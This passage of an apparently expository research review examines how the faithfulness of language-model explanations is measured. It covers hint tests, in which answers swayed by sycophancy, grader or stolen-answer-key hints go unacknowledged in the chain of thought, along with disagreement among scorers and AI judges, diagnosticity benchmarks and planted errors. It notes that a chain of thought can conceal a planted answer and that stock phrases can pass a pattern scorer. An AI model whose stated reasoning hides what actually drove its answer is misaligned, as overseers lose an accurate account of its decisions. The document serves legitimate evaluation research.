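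The study did not measure faithfulness, but it shows why participants' ratings are a poor substitute for measuring it. Naveed and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to give reasons that match how shoppers judge reviews, and they state that the prompt was not meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. Understandability included a question about whether the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Participants strongly favoured the written explanations on understandability overall, although they had no way to know whether the stated reasons were the classifier's real ones.

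### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation with expert opinion can therefore be a reason to doubt a metric as well as a reason to trust it. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) calls its faithfulness metric valid and reliable partly because it correlated at 0.92 with the average scores of language-model judges on 100 explanations. The judges also agreed closely with one another. But unless they had independent evidence about how the model reached its outputs, they could only judge how faithful the explanations *seemed*. The paper adds that the explanations closely resembled the model's own chains of thought, which supports this claim only if those chains were faithful.

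Correlations also don't reflect the level of the scores. If one metric's scores were always 0.3 higher than another's, the two would correlate perfectly, but a developer who accepted explanations scoring above 0.5 might accept most of them with the first metric and hardly any with the second.

Metrics that agree at one level of detail may also disagree at another. Lanham and colleagues' early-answering and adding-mistakes tests ranked eight tasks in nearly the same order of faithfulness, but they could still rank two chains of thought from the same task differently. Only the comparison within a task is relevant to a user deciding whether to believe a particular explanation.

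When two metrics disagree, their correlation doesn't show which one is wrong. The most informative result in Tomsett and colleagues' study came from one metric alone, least-relevant-first deletion, which ranked an edge detector among the best techniques, ahead of some that examine the classifier. The problem with this ranking is clear without a second metric, because the edge detector would have produced the same heatmap for any classifier.

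## Studies that score the same reasoning with different judges

Two faithfulness metrics may disagree because they use different interventions, record different quantities or are meant to test different things. With hint tests, researchers can run the experiment once, save the chains of thought and give the same text to several scorers, so any difference in the results comes from the scorers.

### The hint test step by step

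A hint test checks whether a chain of thought admits to an influence that the experimenter planted. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran one on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). It had four steps:

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. It answered each question again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. The case stayed in the study only if the model's answer had changed to the hinted one.
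4. A scorer read the chain of thought and decided whether it acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of the remaining cases in which it did.

If the hinted answer was B, the hints amounted to the following:

| Hint type | Content |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is B |
| Consistency | The model chose B in an earlier conversation |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt give B as the answer key |
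| Grader | The automated grading system expects B |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key shows that the answer is B |

These hints changed the answer as intended in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about a third. A sixth type of hint moved the hinted answer to the top of the list. The comparison of scorers excludes this type because it added no text for a chain of thought to acknowledge.

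Step 3 provides partial knowledge of how the model reached its answer, which most faithfulness metrics lack. In the cases that remain, the hint probably changed the answer. We can't be certain, because each model answered each question only once without a hint. A model that gives different answers on different runs might have switched anyway, and repeating the unhinted question would show how often this happens. Researchers also dispute whether a chain that omits the hint must be unfaithful.

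### Three scorers, three faithfulness rates

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scorers to the same 10,276 chains.

| Scorer | How it works | Chains scored as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | Searches for 38 patterns, such as "professor believes" | 74.4% |
| Patterns and panel | Uses the same patterns, then has three language models vote on chains with no match | 82.6% |
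| Sonnet | Has Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, read every chain | 69.7% |

The scorers differ in what they count as an acknowledgement. Suppose a model writes in its chain that the professor suggested B, then works through the chemistry and says it reached B independently. The word patterns classify this chain as faithful because it mentions the hint. Sonnet's instructions require the chain to depend on the hint, so mentioning the hint only to dismiss, question or check it does not count.

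Young considers both standards defensible, but dependence fits the definition of faithfulness better in these cases. If the professor's opinion changed the answer, a chain that attributes the answer to the chemistry is a false account, even if it mentions the professor. One of the patterns for unethical hints matches the words "should not use this information", so a model could include those words in its reasoning, give the answer from the stolen key anyway and still pass.

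However, a better standard doesn't guarantee accurate scoring. Sonnet counted one chain as acknowledging a metadata hint because the chain mentioned the "expected format" of the answer, which is a generous reading. The study has no human labels, so it is unknown how often Sonnet applied its instructions correctly.

According to Young's companion study, the panel and Sonnet received the same instructions about dependence, so the difference in standards doesn't distinguish them either. But the panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each chain, while Sonnet saw up to 8,000, including the beginning and the end. The panel could therefore have missed an acknowledgement late in a long chain.

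### Agreement on individual chains

The overall rates hide how often two scorers agree about a particular chain. For sycophancy hints, the verdicts were:

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Patterns and panel: faithful** | 1,095 | 883 |
| **Patterns and panel: unfaithful** | 2 | 54 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what two scorers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

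The scorers agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 chains, or 0.565. Both accepted 1,095 and both rejected 54. The patterns and panel accepted 97.2 per cent of the chains, and Sonnet accepted 53.9 per cent. If their verdicts were independent, they would both accept a chain with probability 0.972 × 0.539 and both reject it with probability 0.028 × 0.461, so chance agreement is 0.537. Kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

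This kappa is close to the highest possible given how many chains each scorer accepted, although it counts as only "slight" agreement by the usual labels. The two scorers could have agreed on at most 1,153 chains (1,097 accepted by both and 56 rejected by both), which would give a kappa of 0.064. The patterns and panel rejected only 56 chains, and Sonnet rejected 54 of them. If the verdicts were unrelated, Sonnet would have rejected about 26 of the 56. On sycophancy hints, Sonnet is much stricter, but there is little sign that the two scorers disagree about which chains are worse.

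Repeating the calculation for the other hints gives a different picture. The last column shows the highest kappa that the two acceptance rates allow.

| Hint type | Patterns and panel | Sonnet | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
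| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Young attributes the disagreements to the two standards rather than to measurement error. This explanation fits the sycophancy hints well. It fits the consistency hints less well, because Sonnet accepted 52 chains there that the supposedly looser scorer rejected, and a scorer that was merely stricter would have accepted none of them.

For grader hints, the two scorers gave opposite verdicts on 543 of the 2,829 chains, or about one in five. Most of these differences cancelled out, with 313 in one direction and 230 in the other, so the scorers' overall rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points. Young concludes that the choice of scorer barely matters for these hints, which is true of the rate, but the choice does matter when deciding whether to believe a particular chain.

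### Which model is most faithful

Changing the scorer also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 when scored by the patterns and panel (98.9 per cent) but seventh when scored by Sonnet (68.3 per cent). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. The companion study describes the rankings as stable across the two scorers, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

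The ranking also depends on the weight given to each type of hint. Sonnet accepted 96.4 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's chains for grader hints but 24.2 per cent for sycophancy hints. The published rate counts every chain equally, so it gives more weight to the hints that changed a model's answers most often. Weighting each type of hint equally, with the same scorer, moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh to third and GPT-OSS-120B from second to fifth.

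DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 per cent with the patterns and panel and 74.8 per cent with Sonnet. Chen, Benton and colleagues found a rate of 39 per cent in an earlier hint experiment, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Scoring may explain the difference from that result, but Young also used more explicit hints, and the model may have been updated since.

The choice of text can matter more than the choice of scorer. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Researchers should therefore specify which text they treat as the explanation before they report a faithfulness rate.

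### How the shared word patterns affect the correlations

These data also give a small example of shared method variance. Young does not report the correlations below, which are newly calculated from the published rates for the 12 models. The last column leaves out Seed-1.6-Flash because it scored far below the other models with every scorer.

| Scorers compared | What they share | Correlation across 12 models | Without Seed-1.6-Flash |
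|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns; patterns and panel | The word patterns | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Patterns and panel; Sonnet | Instructions, but only for chains that match no pattern | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Word patterns; Sonnet | Neither | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Much of the agreement (0.95) between the first two scorers is built in, because both count any chain that matches a pattern as faithful. At least nine in ten of the chains accepted by the patterns and panel had matched a pattern. If the patterns mistake a passing mention for an admission, both scorers make the same mistake. A researcher who compared only these two scorers might therefore overstate their convergent validity.

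Twelve models are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the correlations of 0.95 and 0.80 overlap, at roughly 0.83 to 0.99 and 0.42 to 0.94. The published rates for the word patterns are also inconsistent, because the rates by hint type imply an overall rate of about 82 per cent, not the published 74.4. The higher rate would make the first two scorers even more alike.

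The correlation may also be high because the two scorers that share the patterns share the looser standard, since most of their positive verdicts require only a mention of the hint. The correlations do not distinguish the effect of the shared procedure from that of the shared standard. A researcher could separate the two by asking Sonnet only whether each chain *mentions* the hint, and having the panel apply the dependence standard to every chain, including those that match a pattern.

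### Checking judges against people

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used human annotations to check how accurately two judges, GPT-4o and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, identified whether a chain of thought acknowledged that a hint had influenced the answer. GPT-4o agreed with the annotations 87 per cent of the time and gpt-oss-20b 80 per cent. The annotations confirmed 80 per cent of the acknowledgements that GPT-4o reported, but only 36 per cent of those that gpt-oss-20b reported.

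The published figures, which include false positive rates of 9 and 1 per cent, imply that people found an acknowledgement in only about one chain in six. A judge that always answered "no" would therefore have been right about 84 per cent of the time, more often than gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy was 80 per cent. The figures also imply that each judge found less than a third of the acknowledgements that people found. The paper reports that its overall trends held after a check for such misses, but a faithfulness rate from either judge would probably be too low.

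Judges with similar accuracy can also produce very different rates. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 question-answer pairs as accurate or not. Design choices rarely affected the judges' accuracy, but more detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. A gap of 12.9 points between two faithfulness studies could easily come from the judges alone.

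### Validating a metric with a panel of judges

When they lack human labels, some researchers treat agreement among language models as evidence of validity. The metric in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* scores an explanation on whether it cites the tokens that most affected the output according to gradients, whether its logic leads to the correct conclusion, and how closely it matches the model's chain of thought.

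Five language models each scored the explanations from 0 to 10, and their average scores correlated 0.92 with this metric. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.85. As further validation, the paper reports that the explanations resembled the chains of thought, with a correlation of 0.89.

The kappa of 0.85 is good evidence of reliability, meaning that another panel of similar models would probably give similar scores. The correlation of 0.92 suggests that the metric could replace the panel at lower cost. Neither figure is evidence of validity, because the judges saw only the prompt, the output, the explanation and sometimes the chain of thought.

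Several shared influences could produce the same figures, most directly the scoring criteria. The paper has appeared with two sets of instructions for the judges. One set lists three criteria with the same names as the three parts of the metric, so agreement between the metric and the judges may show only that both applied the same definition. The other awards up to four of the ten points for "mechanistic plausibility", which a persuasive but false explanation could also earn.

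The chain of thought also influences both the metric and the judges' scores. The metric gives higher scores to explanations that resemble the chain, and the first set of instructions tells judges to lower the score of an explanation that contradicts it. The correlation of 0.89 is therefore partly built into the metric. If a chain left out the real reason for an answer, as in the trigonometry example with the planted 4, an explanation that repeated the chain would score higher with both the metric and the judges.

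Judges may also mistake good reasoning for faithfulness when they score an explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt stated that Chad's capital had just been renamed Canberra and asked whether the capital was called Canberra. The model answered "No" and appealed to real-world geography in its explanation. The judges gave the explanation 2.15 out of 10 because it ignored the information in the prompt. But the model's answer ignored that information too, so real-world geography is quite likely why it said "No", and the judges may have penalised an accurate account of a mistake. People in a small, informal comparison scored the explanation only slightly higher, at 3.30.

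### How many independent judges a panel contains

A panel's members can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

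effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between errors)

For the nine judges this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges gave the same label, that label matched the human majority 90.9 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 99.99 per cent.

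With the same correlation, a panel of five judges would be worth about two independent votes. The correlation could be lower or higher for faithfulness scores, and measuring it would require knowing the correct scores. The panel in *Distributional Semantics Tracing* included two closely related models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may have made it less diverse than its size suggests. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

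*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when a judge and the model it was marking gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked that answer as correct. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, especially models from the judge's own family. A judge of explanations might likewise accept any reason it would have given itself. If the judge and the model tend to invent the same respectable reason for an answer, adding judges with the same tendency will make the panel's verdict look more certain without making it more accurate.

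### When one judge rates several qualities

A judge's rating of one quality can also influence its rating of another, as in the halo effect that Thorndike observed. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) collected 12,000 judgments by a version of GPT-4o, which rated answers for correctness, completeness, style, safety and conciseness. A factor analysis found one underlying factor that correlated at 0.81 with correctness, 0.84 with completeness and 0.81 with style, but hardly at all with safety or conciseness. As with the online shoppers' questionnaire, the shared factor could reflect a halo effect or a real overlap between the qualities.

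*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) comes closer to isolating the halo. Twelve language-model judges scored essays on several traits, and a statistical model removed the effects of differences between essays and in the judges' severity. After this adjustment, a judge's scores for different traits still correlated at 0.26 on average. When the same analysis also included two human raters, one of them showed a halo at least as large as any judge's.

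| Set of essays | Median judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The size of the halo depended heavily on the analysis. When the researchers analysed the same human raters without the judges, their values were only 0.00 to 0.26. A halo estimate from one study is therefore a poor guide to how much the same judge's faithfulness ratings depend on plausibility in another study.

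The main experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) use a separate prompt for each quality, but a chain of thought's fluency could still raise its score on each one.

Researchers can test for a halo effect directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a procedure in which a model rates one attribute of something, first on its own and then after a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated attribute. Similarly, a judge could rate the faithfulness of a chain of thought with and without a note that readers had enjoyed its prose. Because the chain would be identical, a consistent rise in the score would have to come from the note.

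## Tests on explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful

Researchers can test a metric on explanations they can already rank by faithfulness, checking whether the more faithful ones score higher. This test is more direct than comparing metrics or judges with one another, which cannot show which of them is right. Psychologists call evidence from such a test known-groups evidence. For example, patients with anxiety disorders scored highest of four diagnostic groups on Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary test X.

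The groups should differ in little besides the construct. If a supposed anxiety test separates hospital patients from students, it may be measuring illness or age. Suitable groups are hard to find for faithfulness. Sun and colleagues study whether training a model to do better on one metric also raises its scores on others. They say that no gold standard exists and do not claim to validate any metric. Researchers who want known groups have to construct them, and the evidence is only as good as their reason for believing that one explanation is more faithful than another.

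### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. For a metric F and explanations u and v,

diagnosticity of F = P(F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

To estimate it, a researcher applies the metric to many pairs and counts the share that it puts in the right order.

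Chan and colleagues acknowledged a paradox in this. Nobody can guarantee that one explanation is more faithful than another while the measurement of faithfulness is still in dispute. They therefore settled for pairs in which u is *very likely* to be the more faithful. If a share ε of the pairs is really in the wrong order, then

measured diagnosticity = (1 − ε) × true diagnosticity + ε × Q

where Q is how often the metric prefers u in those misordered pairs. Since Q and the true diagnosticity both lie between 0 and 1, the measured value can be wrong by at most ε.

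The experiment used two datasets of film reviews, one dataset of news articles, and two text classifiers, one based on the language model BERT and the other a simpler convolutional network (CNN). For each combination of dataset and classifier, Chan and colleagues made 8,000 pairs of attributions. One attribution in each pair gave every token a random score. The other came from a real technique chosen at random from six: LIME, four gradient-based variants, and word omission, which deletes each token in turn and records the fall in the predicted probability. Unlike random scores, the real techniques use information about the classifier, so the real attribution should usually be more faithful.

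| Metric | Diagnosticity with BERT | Diagnosticity with CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (restore tokens from least to most important and correlate importance with probability) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation between each token's importance and the probability without it | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens removed | 67.6% | 64.0% |
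| Decision flip, top token only | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Chan and colleagues recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also took little compute. But the small gaps between the leading metrics are weak evidence that one is better than another. Comprehensiveness scored less than half a percentage point above sufficiency on the CNN, and each figure could be off by up to a full point if even one pair in a hundred was in the wrong order.

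Beating random scores is also a low bar, because random scores ignore the text as well as the classifier. Suppose someone highlighted the words in each film review that appear on a fixed list of praise and insults. These highlights would probably beat random ones on comprehensiveness with any competent sentiment classifier, even though the list was made without consulting the classifier. In practice, people choose between attributions that all look reasonable. A metric could distinguish all of them from noise and still fail to identify the best one, as the edge detector's high rank in Tomsett and colleagues' study suggests.

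Some of the pairs favoured the deletion metrics. Word omission gives the top rank to the token whose removal lowers the probability most, so when comprehensiveness deletes a single token, a random attribution can score as high as word omission but never higher. LIME also perturbs the input, so about a third of the "faithful" attributions came from techniques that share a procedure with the metrics under test. Calculating diagnosticity on the gradient-based attributions alone would show how much this overlap affects the results.

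The last row of the table has a different problem. The top-token metric gives 1 if deleting the highest-ranked token changes the decision and 0 otherwise. According to earlier work cited by Chan and colleagues, this deletion changes the decision at most 14 per cent of the time, so most pairs must tie at 0. The formula counts ties as failures, which pushes the score of any pass-or-fail metric towards zero and makes 50 per cent a poor baseline for it. With half credit for ties, the BERT figure of 8 per cent could rise to as much as 54 per cent. The metric would still be nearly useless for comparing explanations, but because it usually scores them the same, not because it usually scores the wrong one higher.

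### The same answer for different reasons

Random text would not pass for an explanation, so tests of language-model explanations need a different kind of known group. Zaman and Srivastava built one by giving two copies of a model different false beliefs that lead to the same answer. For example, if one copy has the belief that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

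They called this approach causal diagnosticity and applied it to four tasks:

| Task | Example | One copy's reason | The other copy's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? (No) | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ... (France) | Both cities are capitals | Both cities are in those countries |
| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? (2) | Grape and kiwifruit | Countertop and kiwifruit |
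| Multi-hop reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? (Yes) | Khan had seven children and Caesar three | Khan had eleven children and Caesar three |

The metric being tested scores both explanations on the same copy. It gets 1 point if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. A metric that assigns scores at random should therefore average 0.5, however often it produces ties.

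This test is much harder than telling real attributions from noise. The two explanations support the same answer, and in the fact-checking task they are equally untrue of the real world, so a metric cannot distinguish them by rewarding correct answers or familiar facts.

Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics, one of them (CC-SHAP) in two forms, on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open-weight models from 2024. The score for the four tests that corrupt a chain of thought was the fall in the model's confidence in its answer, with the scale reversed for paraphrasing. Each cell below gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then Gemma.

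| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting | Analogy | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
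| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

The filler tokens metric did best overall and was the only one significantly above chance in all eight settings. The multi-hop questions were the hardest. Zaman and Srivastava write that no other metric beat chance on them, but the second form of CC-SHAP reached 0.658 on Gemma, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 200 questions.

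Simulatability stayed at 0.5 throughout, which is unsurprising because both explanations lead the outside predictor to the same answer. Failing to distinguish a true reason from a false one with the same conclusion is a serious weakness in a faithfulness metric.

### Why filler tokens came first

The success of filler tokens is less impressive once one works through the arithmetic. The score is the model's confidence after reading the explanation minus its confidence after reading meaningless fillers in its place. Zaman and Srivastava tried a version in which a single short string of fillers replaces the whole explanation, however long it is. The second quantity is then identical for the two explanations, provided that both lead the model to the same answer, and it cancels when the metric compares them:

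score of faithful − score of unfaithful = confidence after faithful − confidence after unfaithful

The metric gives a better score to whichever explanation leaves the model more confident. If so, the choice of filler should make no difference. On Qwen, dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks all gave the same diagnosticity, 0.948 for fact-checking and 0.786 for analogies. Zaman and Srivastava concluded that the models respond similarly to different fillers, but the cancellation is a simpler reason. It may also explain why this version beat the original, in which the number of fillers depends on the explanation's length. Length probably added noise unrelated to faithfulness.

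Confidence is a good guide here because the main experiments create the false beliefs by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "New Fact: Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling." They don't alter the model's parameters. The faithful explanation repeats that fact and the unfaithful one conflicts with it, so a model that detects the conflict may well become less confident. A metric can therefore do well on this benchmark by detecting disagreement between the explanation and the prompt. It could still miss the invented trigonometry derivation that concealed a planted answer, since that derivation need not have disagreed with anything in its prompt.

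Zaman and Srivastava also repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a technique that writes new facts into the model's parameters. The diagnosticity of filler tokens fell from 0.828 to 0.498 on fact-checking and from 0.630 to 0.496 on counting, but rose from 0.561 to 0.768 on analogies. The parameter edits often failed on fact-checking, which could explain the drop there, but not the drop on counting, where they worked better than the added sentences had. Averaged over the three tasks, the two kinds of editing gave similar results, and Zaman and Srivastava found a significant difference only for fact-checking.

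Most of the explanations were synthetic, which ensured that they mentioned the false beliefs. A user, however, would see explanations that the model wrote itself. On those from Qwen, the leading metric, filler tokens, scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks, which is close to guessing. Paraphrasing did best, reaching 0.670 on multi-hop questions. Zaman and Srivastava note that on analogies and counting the model's own explanations often failed to reflect the edits, so the explanations treated as faithful may not have been. They also report that the overall difference from synthetic explanations was not statistically significant.

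The results also depend heavily on the model. The main experiments used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. On the instruction-trained version of the same size, the score for filler tokens fell from 0.828 to 0.578 on fact-checking and rose from 0.561 to 0.934 on analogies. On larger instruction-trained models, the analogy score fell to 0.358 at 32 billion parameters and 0.218 at 72 billion.

On counting questions with the 32-billion-parameter model, filler tokens scored 0.942 and paraphrasing 0.117. A score that far below 0.5 means that paraphrasing separated the pairs almost as well as filler tokens did, but usually scored the unfaithful explanation higher. A fall in confidence counts as evidence of faithfulness under filler tokens and against it under paraphrasing, so the two metrics can easily rank the same pair in opposite ways. Paraphrasing assumes that rewording a faithful explanation doesn't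 change the answer's probability. The low score suggests that this assumption was wrong for these explanations, or that the small model that reworded them damaged their content.

### Checking the benchmark

Causal diagnosticity depends on its edits working, which Zaman and Srivastava checked with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If an edit has worked, the edited copy should have lower perplexity on its own explanation than on the other copy's. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but of fewer than half the analogy pairs. They suspect that the edits conflicted with widely known facts. For example, a sentence that names Paris as the capital of France is easy to predict even if the prompt gives a different capital.

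Errors of this kind can make a good metric look bad. If a share e of the pairs is in the wrong order, and the metric is equally good at recognising the more faithful explanation in either case, then

measured diagnosticity = D × (1 − e) + (1 − D) × e

where D is the true diagnosticity. A metric with a true diagnosticity of 0.8 would appear to score 0.44 if 60 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. CC-SHAP's scores on analogies, 0.318 for Qwen and 0.939 for Gemma, are therefore hard to interpret. One model may have accepted the edits and the other rejected them, or CC-SHAP may simply behave differently on the two models. Perplexity is an indirect check too, since a model can find a sentence surprising because of its wording and still hold the belief that it expresses.

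Giving half credit for ties solves the baseline problem in Chan and colleagues' formula, but it hides how often a metric ties. When Zaman and Srivastava scored the filler-tokens metric as pass-or-fail, based on whether the answer changed, its diagnosticity on Qwen's fact-checking pairs was 0.500, compared with 0.828 for the graded score. A score of 0.500 could mean that the metric tied on every pair or that it was right on half and wrong on half. Researchers might be able to repair a metric that ties on every pair by making its scale finer, but one that is right on half and wrong on half has no information to recover. Reporting the share of ties separately would distinguish the two cases.

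Damaged text is another source of error. In one example, given the statement that Satchel Paige played hurling, the model was 96 per cent confident that he did not play baseball. When early answering cut the explanation off at "Satchel Paige profess", the model's confidence in "No" fell to 5 per cent. The answer may have depended on the missing words, or the broken word may have disrupted the model's prediction. Zaman and Srivastava wrote rules to cut explanations at more natural places, which narrowed the gap between the two models on every task except analogies.

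The most basic difficulty is that inserting an explanation can change the process it is supposed to explain. Suppose researchers have planted in a copy of the model the belief that Rihanna is a researcher. The explanation "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" is then unfaithful to how the copy answers unaided. But the chain-of-thought metrics put this sentence into the copy's reasoning before asking for the answer. The copy may then say "No" because of the inserted sentence, in which case the explanation labelled unfaithful did produce the answer. Because the label is based on the planted belief, it usually matches the metric's result only if that belief still determines the answer after the sentence is added.

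The design comes closer than most to establishing the actual process because it manipulates a cause of the answer rather than only grading the text. However, it cannot test metrics such as counterfactual-edit tests, which require the model to write a new explanation after each change to the input and so cannot score a supplied pair.

### Labels from experts

Known cases can also come from human labels. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four language models on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps responsible.

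The specialists first worked separately, then discussed doubtful cases and finally cross-checked each other's labels. Cohen's kappa for the final labels was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. That is high, but it was measured after the two had discussed their differences and discarded the cases they could not settle, so it is little evidence of whether a different pair of specialists would have produced the same labels.

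The two specialists also could not see how the models reached their answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their labels as based on observable signals that stand in for the hidden process. The most common was a skipped step, at 24 per cent of the signals, followed by selective explanation at 20 per cent. Both are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but an explanation that skips a step is accurate if the model skipped that step in reaching its answer. A model can also start from a hint and still write a complete derivation with no visible gap.

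The labels were also related to whether the answer was right:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| **Wrong answer** | 189 | 204 | 52% |

This amounts to a correlation of 0.29 between faithfulness and correctness, which is too weak for the specialists to have simply been grading the answers. Models may describe themselves less accurately on questions that are too hard for them, or a wrong answer may have made the specialists look harder for faults in the reasoning. The labels alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

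Shen and colleagues used the collection to test eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains. They reported the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged chains that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that were flagged. On average across the 16 combinations of model and subject, a language-model judge that assessed whole chains scored 62, compared with 45 for adding mistakes, 41 for early answering and 32 for random guessing.

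Random guessing is too weak a baseline. About a third of the chains are labeled unfaithful, so a detector that flagged every chain without examining its text would have an F1 of about 50. The two corruption tests did no better than that.

The specialists and the judge both read the chain for signs of bad faith or broken logic, whereas the corruption tests measured how the answer responded to changes in the text. Because the judge shared a method with the specialists who supplied the labels, its advantage does not establish that judges measure faithfulness and corruption tests do not. It does show that a language model can partly reproduce what specialists notice, which is useful if one trusts the specialists. Judges disagreed with each other in hint tests, which is a reason to check even this ability for each judge. Whether the specialists or the judge noticed the real process remains open,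 and Shen and colleagues leave that question to future work with tools that inspect a model's internals.

The judge did at least partly distinguish faithfulness from accuracy. In 14 of the 16 combinations, it matched the labels better than a second judge that looked for errors in individual steps. Shen and colleagues point out that an explanation can contain a mistake and still be faithful, if the model made that mistake while working out its answer.

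### Planted errors

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, deliberately damaged good explanations, so they did not need human judgements about hidden processes. They started from 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. In one set, a language model rewrote a single step near the middle so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the step before. In another, they deleted 10 to 70 per cent of the middle steps.

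They then asked three language-model judges whether the altered step followed from the earlier ones, and asked the same question about the original step.

| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Original steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best judge on the altered steps alone. With the original steps included and both kinds weighted equally, its accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for o4-mini and 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. Known bad cases are of little use without known good ones, because a judge can catch every bad case by flagging every step.

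The judges did worse with whole solutions. They reported an error in 88 to 94 per cent of the damaged solutions, but also in 40 to 55 per cent of the intact ones, and they named the exact step in only 56 to 68 per cent of the damaged ones. They also scored completeness too generously, and the average was still about 3 out of 4 when 70 per cent of the middle steps were missing. The reference scores for completeness came from GPT-4.1, which had access to the original solution and the deleted steps. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges, so it may have agreed with the reference partly because it tends to score in similar ways in both roles.

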